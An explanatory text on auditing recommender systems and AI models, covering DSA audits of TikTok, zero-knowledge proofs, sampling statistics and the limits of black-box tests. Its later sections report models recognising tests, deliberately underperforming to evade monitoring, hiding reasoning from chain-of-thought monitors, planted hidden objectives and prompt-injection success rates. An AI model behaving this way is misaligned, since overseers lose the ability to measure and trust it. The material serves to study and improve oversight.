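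The regulation allows either the platform or a third party to run the room. A platform that runs it can see from the access logs what the researchers are looking for, so a third party is the safer choice when the research could embarrass the platform.

With **supervised queries**, the auditor submits calculations and a supervisor releases only totals and averages, never individual records. Overlapping queries can still reveal one person's data. Suppose 1,000 teenagers watched an average of 60 minutes a day, and a second query gives an average of 59.95 minutes for 999 of them. The totals are 60,000 and about 59,890 minutes, so the remaining teenager watched about 110 minutes. To prevent this, the supervisor has to refuse such queries or add small random errors to the answers. If the platform is the supervisor, it could also cite privacy to reject inconvenient queries, so the auditor should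 list every refusal in the report.

### Cryptographic proofs about a hidden model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *NanoZK* (2026) applies the idea to language models:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of parameters without revealing them.
2. The auditor sends a question.
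3. The provider returns the answer with a proof for each layer of the model.
4. The auditor checks every proof against the commitment, and checks that the output of each layer is the input of the next.

If all the checks succeed, the committed model produced that answer. The auditor would catch a provider that had switched to a cheaper model, secretly compressed the model or returned a stored answer. If the commitment matches the model an assessor examined earlier, the auditor also knows that the assessed model gave this answer. Other users could still get a different model, unless the provider must also produce proofs for a random sample of their requests.

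Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use such proofs to check a model's score on texts that the auditor chooses. A common score for language models is the loss:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to each actual next fragment of text)

A lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives every correct fragment 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39. The provider commits to the parameters before it proves the score. The auditor should keep the texts secret until the provider has made that commitment, or the provider could train the model on them.

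Neither method shows that an answer is true or fair. A proof can establish that a hidden hiring model gave a woman 62 points and an otherwise identical man 70, but the auditor still has to choose the test cases and decide what difference is acceptable. The proofs also don't reveal what data the provider trained the model on.

Producing proofs has become fast enough for occasional checks of smaller models. Liang and colleagues measured 41 to 59 seconds per proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second for texts of 512 fragments. If each text needed 131 seconds, 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours, which is acceptable for a yearly audit but much too slow for checking every conversation. These timings cover only some of a model's operations. *NanoZK* measured proofs only for small components, and its figures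 for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, are projections.

Many current models are far larger than those Liang and colleagues timed. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as the largest model in their tests. Proving time grew more slowly than model size in those tests, which is encouraging, but this doesn't establish how long a complete proof for a leading model would take. An authority that can enter the data centre can instead compare hashes of the files on the servers, which takes much less computation. Proofs are more useful when the provider won't let auditors in but agrees to produce proofs for them.

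## Testing from outside and working out what a sample shows

An auditor with only ordinary accounts can still learn a good deal about a recommender system. In a simulated-user audit, software operates several accounts that differ in one respect and records what each is shown. The method suits duties that depend on how a system treats different people, such as the ban in Article 28(2) of the DSA on showing minors adverts based on profiling.

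### Designing the accounts

Solarova and colleagues proposed a test of this ban. *The DSA's Blind Spot* describes a modified version that three of the four researchers later ran on TikTok, as part of a larger team, in December 2025.

| Step | Proposal | Audit of TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the duty into a measurable difference | Do minors see fewer adverts that match their interests than adults do? | Do adverts match an account's interest more often than chance would explain? |
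| Design matched accounts | Ages 14–17 and 18–25, otherwise alike | Ages 16–17 and 20–21, same gender and interest, all in Germany |
| Fix their behaviour | Search for and watch videos on one interest | The same for a day, then watch, like and save matching videos and skip the rest |
| Collect results | For example, 20 days at up to an hour a day | 10 days at an hour a day, with both accounts of a pair running at once |
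| Estimate the background | Not specified | Count adverts on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests |
| Compare | Profiling, unless minors see significantly fewer matching adverts | Subtract the background from each account's share of matching adverts |

The first step is the hardest, because nobody can see on a screen whether an advert is "based on profiling". An outsider sees only whether it matches the interest that the account has displayed. Some matches occur anyway, since cosmetics companies advertise to everyone. The TikTok audit therefore calculated:

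profiling effect = share of the account's adverts that match its interest − share on that topic among same-age accounts with other interests

For the adult interested in fitness, 58 of 301 adverts (19.3 per cent) were about fitness, compared with 19 of 214 (8.9 per cent) for the other adults. The effect was 10.4 percentage points.

The team kept the age gap small so that differences would reflect legal status more than taste. The only indication of age on each account was the date of birth given at registration.

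Controlling an account's behaviour is technically demanding. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report by the Slovak institute behind both studies, explains that a language model checks each video's description to determine whether the video fits the account's interest. This has to happen quickly, because pausing for a few seconds on a 15-second video already looks like interest. In a test on vaccines, climate change and other contested subjects, the model identified the topic correctly for 95 to 98 per cent of hand-labelled videos. An auditor who reuses such a model for beauty or gaming should test it again on those topics.

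The auditor should also check that the accounts have acquired the intended profiles. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) trained accounts to appear left- or right-leaning and used the recommended videos to confirm that the training had worked for 17 of them. They also ran five untrained accounts for comparison.

### Background noise and blocked accounts

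Two accounts that behave identically can get very different feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two such accounts at the same time, each watching 250 videos per session over four sessions. They compared the videos' hashtags, so that two videos sharing 2 of 10 hashtags counted as 20 per cent alike. On average the feeds were 10 per cent alike, compared with 35 per cent in the earlier study they were repeating.

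A large difference between a minor's feed and an adult's may therefore be due to chance. To check, the auditor needs at least two identical accounts in each group, and can then compare the differences between groups with the differences within them. The TikTok audit had only one account for each combination of age and interest. Its background figure shows how common a topic was, but not how much the feeds of two identical teenage accounts would have differed.

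Platforms also try to stop automated accounts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and another 15 afterwards. The team requested the accounts' data under EU data protection law and found that the watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website. An auditor who compared accounts that liked videos on the website with accounts that didn't might therefore have compared two groups that TikTok treated as identical.

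Automated accounts may breach a platform's terms of service, but both teams argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits them for research on systemic risks. The article gives researchers access to public data but doesn't mention invented accounts, so an auditor should get legal advice before using them.

### What the audit found about minors and adverts

The team dropped the pair of politics accounts because neither the software nor the human reviewers could reliably classify the videos they received. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which the software classified 1,346 as commercial. Two researchers each checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the software about the type of advert in 102 and 100 cases respectively.

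The table gives the number of adverts that matched each account's interest, with the background in brackets. Formal adverts are those companies buy from TikTok. The last column covers influencers' paid partnerships and brands' own promotions, most of them unlabelled.

| Account | Formal adverts | Other commercial videos |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 (2 of 7) | 136 of 148 (5 of 89) |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 (86 of 509) | 154 of 240 (12 of 326) |
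| Fitness, minor | None shown (1 of 28) | 40 of 45 (10 of 192) |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 (19 of 214) | 214 of 233 (82 of 333) |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 (2 of 21) | 41 of 44 (0 of 193) |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 (28 of 307) | 82 of 93 (4 of 473) |

*The DSA's Blind Spot* concludes that TikTok complies with Article 28(2). The data clearly show that minors saw far fewer formal adverts than adults did (28 compared with 515), but 28 adverts are too few to establish profiling or rule it out. Three of the gaming minor's seven formal adverts were about gaming. The difference from the background is statistically significant in the study's own test, although the paper also describes the numbers as too small for reliable inference. In an exact test, which suits small samples better, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8 per cent of the time.

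About nine in ten of the other commercial videos matched the minors' interests. These videos fall outside the DSA's definition of an advertisement because nobody pays the platform to promote them, so the matches don't breach Article 28(2). The researchers want the EU to widen the definition. But the matches partly result from ordinary personalisation, because a feed full of make-up videos will contain a lot of make-up promotion. The audit shows that the ban doesn't cover most of the commercial content these minors saw, but not that TikTok selects promotions for them separately.

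### A reason that could not be true

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) also used simulated accounts in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. They compared TikTok's reasons for its recommendations with what the accounts had done, and found that TikTok gave the false reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of videos.

Solarova and colleagues attribute the 34 per cent to several accounts, but the original study's abstract reports it for only one, so it is a poor estimate of how often TikTok misinforms users in general. It is still strong evidence that the explanations are unreliable, because the researchers knew everything the account had done, and a single impossible reason would have been enough to show this. An auditor should not use such explanations to establish which data a recommender system uses. It is also wise to save dated screenshots, since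 the explanations had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Donated data and direct queries

The simulated accounts in the TikTok audit were new and had one interest each, whereas real teenagers have several interests and often years of history. Data from real users avoid this problem, and in the EU people can request their own records from a platform and donate them to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) combined such records with automated accounts, and acknowledges that its volunteers were not necessarily representative of TikTok's users. Donated data are better than simulated accounts for finding out what people really saw, but worse for finding out why. For example, they can't isolate the effect of age, because a 16-year-old and a 20-year-old usually watch different things.

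A direct query to a platform's research interface returns posts rather than the feed a particular user received, so it cannot test compliance with Article 28(2). It can help show how much content on a topic exists, though the results may be skewed. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, found demographic biases and inconsistent metadata in TikTok's interface. With a chatbot, a direct query tests the system itself, and an auditor can easily send thousands of queries.

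### What a test without failures proves

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 2,000 questions drawn at random from real use and finds no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0015

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 failures per million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good estimate of this upper limit. The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of real use, that one answer doesn't affect another, that the auditor recognises every failure and that the system stays the same.

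Samples in DSA audits are often far smaller. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined how the first risk assessments and audit reports used sampling. EY checks 25 cases when there are more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it finds an exception. Deloitte's audit of Zalando tested 16 notices. KPMG takes larger random samples when the risk is higher. Deloitte uses mathematical models but doesn't name them in its reports, so readers can't repeat the calculation.

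| Result | Highest failure rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failure in 16 cases | 17% |
| No failure in 25 cases | 11% |
| One failure in 40 cases | 11% |
| No failure in 59 cases | 5% |
| No failure in 2,000 cases | 0.15% |

EY's report on Snapchat sets an error limit of 5 per cent. If auditors relied on random checks alone, they would need 59 cases without a failure to show that the error rate is below this limit, so 25 cases are not enough. But auditors also have other evidence, such as code and records of changes, and 25 cases may be enough if simple software treats every case alike. A sample of 25 is much weaker evidence about decisions by thousands of human moderators.

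### Margins of error and differences between groups

If the chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 random questions acceptably, its pass rate in the sample is 90 per cent. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

If 900 of 1,000 sampled answers pass, the model's true pass rate is probably between 88.1 and 91.9 per cent. The Chinese standard sets a pass mark of 90 per cent for content, and a model with a true rate of 89 per cent would still pass on a single sample of 1,000 about one time in six.

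Comparing two groups takes more cases. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of equally qualified women. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

This assumes two separate random groups of equal size. If the auditor submits each CV twice and changes only the applicant's sex, fewer CVs may be enough, because differences in qualifications cancel out. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many cases.

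With 200 applicants per group, the auditor would detect the five-point gap about 17 per cent of the time. A finding of no significant difference would therefore be almost no evidence of equal treatment. Auditors who report such a finding should also state how large a difference their test could have detected.

### The population behind the sample

These figures describe only the population the auditor sampled, so the auditor must first check that the list of cases is complete. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) did this for Instagram in *From Reports to Reality*, checking whether the totals in its first four DSA transparency reports matched the subtotals, whether the reports agreed with the public database of moderation decisions, and whether the figures were consistent over time.

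Instagram's third report listed 17,991,379 account terminations, but the database contained only 12,560,641 for the same period, 30 per cent fewer. For the fourth report, the database contained more terminations than the report did, 23,721,798 compared with 18,462,723. In the first report, 71.4 million of the 76.3 million content removals belonged to no named category.

Different definitions may explain some of this, since the reports count "terminations" and the database counts "restrictions". The comparison doesn't show which figures are wrong. But the database may be missing more than five million terminations from the third period, and a random sample drawn from it would have missed them too, however large it was. Similarly, a chatbot's score on a company's own question bank only measures how it handles those questions, which may have little in common with what users ask.

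Clustered questions make a sample less informative than it looks. Suppose the 1,000 questions consist of 100 requests, each in ten wordings. If r measures how alike the results within a request are, from 0 to 1, the sample is worth:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × r) independent questions

With r at 0.5, the effective sample is about 182 questions, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 4.4 percentage points. The effect can be even larger when a test finds no failures. If 2,000 questions consist of 100 requests, each worded 20 ways, and the wording never changes the result, the auditor has effectively run 100 tests, and the true failure rate could be 3 per cent.

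The 7,095 videos in the TikTok audit are clustered too, because they come from six accounts. For the unlabelled and influencer promotions, the profiling effect was larger for the minor than for the adult in all three pairs. If age made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in eight. Adding accounts would have helped far more than adding hours. Three interests in one country are too few to support the view in *The DSA's Blind Spot* that its findings can be generalised to other topics and locations.

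Personalisation creates a further problem, because an average can hide the system's poor treatment of one group. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of questions from people in crisis, who send 1 per cent of all questions. Those harmful answers make up 0.1 per cent of all answers, and a random sample of 2,000 questions would miss them entirely about 14 per cent of the time. A random sample of 30 questions from people in crisis would include at least one harmful answer about 96 per cent of the time. An auditor who knows which groups are at risk should therefore sample each one separately, which is called stratified sampling.

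The choice of metric can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. Mosnar and colleagues found that feeds in most of the countries they tested looked almost unrelated to American feeds under a strict measure of similarity, but about 65 per cent alike under a lenient one. The test of advertising to minors has the same weakness, because Solarova and colleagues' proposal lets the auditor compare either the number or the share of matching adverts. In the TikTok data, minors saw 4 matching formal adverts and adults saw 109, so TikTok passes easily if the auditor compares numbers. The shares were 14 per cent for minors and 21 per cent for adults, a difference that could easily be chance with so few adverts. The proposal treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of profiling, so TikTok fails if the auditor compares shares.

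That rule also makes a platform more likely to fail when the auditor collects less data. It would be better to choose the metric and the largest tolerable profiling effect before the test, and to find a breach only if the whole range of plausible values lies above that limit. If the range includes the limit, the auditor needs more accounts.

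## Judging what the evidence proves about an opaque model

A large random sample can show how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, but the result holds only for the version the auditor tested and for questions like those in the sample. Customers and regulators often want broader assurance, such as that the chatbot is safe and will remain so. The table sorts some typical claims by how well an audit can currently test them.

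| Claim | What an audit can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Our rules ban the use of watch history in the 'Popular' feed" | Establish it | The auditor can read the rules |
| "We have a written risk assessment for autoplay" | Establish it | The auditor can inspect the document |
| "On 3 March the hiring tool gave this CV 62 points" | Establish it | The auditor can run the test and save the result |
| "Fewer than 1% of the chatbot's answers contain a serious error" | Support it, with a stated margin | A random sample resembles the answers it came from |
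| "The shares of men and women the tool shortlists differ by less than five points" | Support it, with a stated margin | The same is true of a random sample from each group |
| "No question will produce a harmful answer" | Not establish it | Nobody can try every question |
| "The chatbot will be as safe next year" | Not establish it | The model, its instructions and its users may all change |
| "These are the model's reasons for rejecting her" | Not establish it | No method reliably finds all the reasons behind an output |

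### Controls, records and single results

An audit can establish that a control exists, that the company kept a record, or that a particular input gave a particular result, because the auditor can observe each of these directly. Such findings are narrow. A log may show that a manager approved a new ranking model at 10:04, but not that the manager read the test results first. A company could also write its risk assessment after the launch and backdate it, so the auditor should check the document's edit history.

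Audits are better at refuting claims of safety than at confirming them, because a single result can disprove a much broader claim. If a company says its chatbot never gives dieting tips to minors, one such tip to an account registered to a 14-year-old refutes the claim.

An auditor can sometimes establish a broad claim by examining the software around the model. Suppose a company says its AI agent can't make a payment of more than 500 euros. If the agent can pay only from one bank account, and the bank blocks any larger payment from it, the claim is true however the model behaves. Testing the model could never prove this. The agent might still pay an 800-euro invoice in two instalments, so the auditor should check whether the company also needs a daily limit. Providers who want a firm audit conclusion should enforce their most important limits outside the model wherever they can.

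### Error rates and group differences

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) sets out what an auditor has to specify before testing whether a model treats groups alike. The model complies if:

g(f, Q) ≤ δ

Here f is the model, Q is the set of cases on which the auditor tests it, g is the measured difference between the groups and δ is the largest difference the rules allow. As with the adverts shown to minors, the auditor can reach a conclusion only if the whole plausible range for the difference lies on one side of δ. The auditor must also assume that f stays the same throughout the audit.

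*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) also treats an audit as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty rather than a search for failures. Its method for choosing queries needed about a tenth as many as ordinary sampling in two tests of language models, one on detecting hate speech and one on inferring people's professions. Needing fewer queries would help outside auditors, who often pay for each one.

However, the margin covers only chance variation in sampling, and an auditor's own choices can matter more. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research group that tests leading AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and warned that the result depended heavily on METR's methodological choices. In such cases, the auditor should publish the result under each defensible choice, because a single figure with a narrow margin would look far more certain than it is. METR also disclosed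 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, which readers need to know to judge how complete the published evidence is.

### Too many inputs to test

A chatbot accepts more inputs than anyone could test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but the meaningful ones are still too numerous to test, and real conversations are much longer.

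Even an excellent test score leaves room for failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing a model it released in September, includes attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The model resisted 99.79 per cent of them, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. If every new attack had the same 0.21 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

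- 19 per cent after 100 attacks;
- 88 per cent after 1,000 attacks.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may do better than this, but the live service may have further safeguards. The result supports the claim that the model resists nearly all attacks of the kinds OpenAI tried, which is a real improvement, but not the claim that no attack will work. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), noting that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

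### What black-box queries can guarantee

Companies can also change a model after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) examines how much an auditor's queries can guarantee if the company may replace the audited model with any other that gives the same answers to those queries. It considers models that answer yes or no and come from a known set H of possible models. An audit is "manipulation-proof" to within ε if:

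the largest |μ(h) − estimate| ≤ ε, for all models h in H that give the same answers to the auditor's queries

Here μ(h) is the true value of whatever the auditor wants to measure, such as the gap between the shares of men and women that a hiring tool shortlists.

Suppose a hiring tool has only 10,000 possible applicants, half of them women. An auditor submits 1,000 randomly chosen CVs from each group, and the tool shortlists 300 men and 300 women, so the estimated gap in shortlisting rates is zero. If the tool stays the same, the true gap is probably within about four percentage points of that estimate.

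Suppose the company switches to a model that gives the same 2,000 answers but shortlists all the remaining men and none of the remaining women. It shortlists 4,300 of 5,000 men (86 per cent) and 300 of 5,000 women (6 per cent), a gap of 80 points. Repeating the auditor's queries would not reveal this gap. The auditor would have to submit 9,500 of the 10,000 CVs to guarantee that the estimate is within five points of the true gap for every possible replacement model.

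That is the worst case, in which H contains every possible model. If the auditor knows that the tool shortlists everyone above a cut-off on a 100-point test, seven queries are enough to find the cut-off, because each one can halve the remaining possibilities. No other cut-off would give the same seven answers, so the company can't change the cut-off without changing at least one answer. Large neural networks are so flexible that they are probably much closer to the worst case.

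The result means that answers to past queries can't guarantee how a different model will behave. It does not mean that black-box tests are useless or that companies are likely to cheat. An auditor with more access could read the code and might find that the company uses a simple cut-off, which would shrink H. The auditor could also use a cryptographic commitment or a comparison of files to check that the company has kept the same model, in which case the ordinary margin of four points still applies. An auditor with only black-box access can return unannounced and submit new CVs, which would probably expose the model in the example at once.

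Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the audited model it could see. More queries and a larger network improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than seeing inside the model did. But seeing inside was decisive for detecting whether a developer had manipulated the model's reported answers. The audited models in both tasks were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may differ for a commercial hiring tool. The results still suggest that an auditor who can't get the parameters should negotiate for more queries when measuring group differences, but shouldn't accept them as a substitute when the company's honesty is in doubt.

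### Did the auditor test the right system?

The name of a model doesn't identify what the auditor tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model for their potential to help people misuse biology. On requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, the results were:

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| Early variant without the separate biological filters | Rarely refused |
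| Updated variant, which OpenAI supplied after SecureBio reported the problem | Refused every request |
| Variants with all the safeguards of the public service | Refused throughout |

In one of these tests, GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused or always refused, depending on the variant. SecureBio states that the variants it assessed shared the same checkpoint, or saved set of parameters, and differed in their safeguards. Comparing the parameter files might therefore not have told the variants apart.

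SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Anyone who wants to apply its results to the public service needs evidence that OpenAI changed nothing relevant between the tests and the release. An audit report should therefore list the model version, the hidden instructions, the filters, the tools the model can use and the dates of the tests. After the release, the auditor can repeat a sample of the tests through an ordinary account.

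The SecureBio case also shows how useful testing before release can be. OpenAI corrected a weakness in the model that its outer filters would have hidden from ordinary users, but that could have mattered if somebody got past the filters.

A mistake in the test setup can also make the published result wrong. OpenAI misconfigured its original evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, and revised the scores 19 days after the release.

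### Models that recognise a test

An audited party, whether a company or a model, can behave differently under test than in ordinary use. This has become a practical problem for auditors of language models, which increasingly recognise tests. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, described how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that researchers were evaluating it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the card's main findings and concluded that future models in the series will always know when someone is testing them unless OpenAI changes course.

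Mowshowitz may be right, but signs of awareness are hard to interpret. OpenAI measures a broader habit, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI counts only cases where the model writes this reasoning down, so a higher count could mean that a model recognises more tests or that it mentions them more often. A lower count wouldn't be reassuring either, because OpenAI's alignment researchers warn that such reasoning may not stay visible in the text as training continues.

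Recognising a test is harmless in itself, because a model may still behave as it otherwise would, just as a student may give the same answer in an exam as at home. OpenAI uses a separate term, "oversight gaming", for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about grading in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show.

If a model does behave better whenever it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is too low:

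measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of risky questions in real use, but detects 60 per cent of an auditor's test questions and answers those safely. The auditor would measure a failure rate of 0.8 per cent. Asking ten times as many questions would narrow the margin of error around 0.8 per cent but would not bring the estimate closer to 2 per cent. If the chatbot detected every test, the auditor would find no failures.

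More realistic tests reduce this problem. OpenAI, for instance, ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent. An auditor can also compare test results with logs of real conversations. If the failure rates on similar questions clearly differ, the auditor should rely on the logs and report the difference as a finding.

### What a model's explanations and internal activity show

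TikTok's feed once showed users reasons that could not have been true, and a language model's account of its own reasoning may also be unreliable. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Reading it often helps an auditor understand an error, but a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

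Interpretability research tries to provide such techniques by studying the activity inside a model. For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand models fully, by breaking them down into components and describing how these work together. That has proved difficult, and on 3 December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's researchers had made a year earlier.

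The tools remain useful despite the change of aim. Anthropic's team is making progress in translating internal activity into text, and the company already uses monitors built on such tools in its live services and interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main defence. One reason for the work is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

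An auditor who finds a pattern in a model's internal activity still needs to test whether it affects the output. Suppose a hiring tool gives a man 70 points and an otherwise identical woman 62, and the auditor finds an internal signal that tracks the applicant's sex. The signal might have no effect on the score, so the auditor can suppress it and run both CVs again. If the gap falls from eight points to two, the signal probably contributed to the gap. The auditor still wouldn't know what causes the remaining two points, or whether suppressing the signal disturbed something else.

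Anthropic's researchers used a similar approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. This was good evidence that recognising tests had improved some of its results, which the auditors could not have learned from its answers alone. The case influenced other researchers, including the speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about DeepMind's change of direction.

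Even limited internal access can help. In another part of their study, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer of internal activity closest to the output greatly improved detection, while further layers added little. More access didn't always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the detectors' training. An auditor who uses a lie detector should therefore report which kinds of lies it was trained on, and shouldn't treat a failure to detect lies as proof of honesty. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, while a team with only API access did not.

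Many duties don't require an auditor to know a model's reasons. To prove that the hiring tool discriminates, it may be enough to show that changing only the applicant's sex changes the score, which black-box tests can establish for each pair of CVs. Wherever the law allows, auditors should test what happens when an input changes instead of asking why the model did something.

### Harms that depend on users and society

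Even full knowledge of a model would not show how it affects people. Suppose 30 per cent of teenagers with many sad videos in their feeds report low mood, compared with 20 per cent of other teenagers. The videos may have made some of them unhappy, but unhappy teenagers may also watch more sad videos, or trouble at school may lead to both the low mood and the viewing. A controlled experiment can separate these explanations only for the weeks it lasts, and it becomes less reliable if the teenagers send each other videos, because one group's feeds then affect the other group.

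Effects on a whole society are even harder to prove. An auditor can establish that an app recommended a candidate's videos 40 million times, and perhaps estimate how many fewer views the candidate would have had under different settings. But the auditor can't establish from this whether the app decided the election, because each election happens only once and there is no identical country without the app to compare it with. The auditor can still judge whether the provider took the risk seriously and whether its measures changed the feed.

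*Audit Me If You Can* warns that a model can satisfy a fairness metric and still cause substantial harm that the metric doesn't capture. A hiring tool might shortlist equal shares of men and women while rejecting everyone who took time off for cancer treatment. Auditors would be less likely to miss such a harm if they spoke to rejected applicants before choosing the metric.

### How far the comparison with financial audits holds

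Defenders of algorithm audits can reply that no audit offers certainty. Financial auditors check samples and give reasonable assurance, and they sometimes miss large frauds. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before 1.9 billion euros of its reported cash turned out not to exist. Investors still want audited accounts because audits catch many errors and discourage others. Similarly, aviation authorities certify aircraft without testing every possible flight.

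This argument is a good reason to keep algorithm audits even though they can't prove a model safe. It gives less support for trusting them as much as financial audits, for several reasons.

| | Accounts | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor samples from | A finite list of transactions | A practically unlimited range of inputs |
| Period | A past year that no longer changes | Usually future use, often of a newer version |
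| Internal checks | Entries must balance, so many errors show up elsewhere | A wrong answer needn't conflict with anything |
| Size of an error | Errors add up in euros | One answer can do more harm than thousands of others |
| Criteria and methods | Developed over more than a century | Still unsettled |

According to Verma and colleagues, AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise that finance, healthcare and software have. This is one reason accounting firms decline to give assurance on platforms' algorithms in general.

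The comparison with aircraft has a different weakness. A wing that withstands one and a half times the highest expected load will also withstand smaller loads of the same kind, so a few severe tests cover many ordinary flights. Language models have no such margin, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in a hundred wordings may still answer it in another, even one that looks less threatening. Unlike a wing, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

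Algorithm audits most resemble financial audits when they test claims about the past and about controls. "A manager approved every change to the ranking model in 2026" is close to an ordinary audit question, since the auditor can list the changes and check a sample of approvals. Michael Power, an accounting scholar whom Verma and colleagues quote, calls auditing "an active process of making things auditable". Companies' accounts are easier to audit because the law requires companies to keep books. Lawmakers could similarly require AI providers to keep every version of a model, its settings and a protected sample of its logs, which would give auditors evidence for some claims they can now only guess about.

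### What monitoring and incident reports add

Continuous monitoring examines the deployed system on users' real inputs. This avoids much of the doubt about whether the auditor tested the right version, and it allows changes to be detected soon after they happen. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour in all external use that involves tools.

However, the number of alerts depends on the monitor's detection rate as well as the number of failures. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful and the monitor detects 80 per cent of them, producing 800 alerts. If the next version of the model is harder to monitor and the detection rate falls to 40 per cent, the same number of harmful conversations will produce only 400 alerts. The company could mistake this drop for an improvement. To check, the auditor can insert known harmful conversations and count how many the monitor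 catches, although real cases may be harder to spot.

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor, which could explain some of the difference. But that finding came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so the fall in misbehaviour may well be real. An auditor should still ask for each model's detection rate before accepting that serious misbehaviour halved.

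Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for such reports, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company is also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Six reports don't give a failure rate, because outsiders don't know how many incidents OpenAI missed or decided not to publish. A company that looks harder may also report more incidents than a less careful competitor. The reports are most useful as new test cases and for checking whether last year's audit would have caught the problem.

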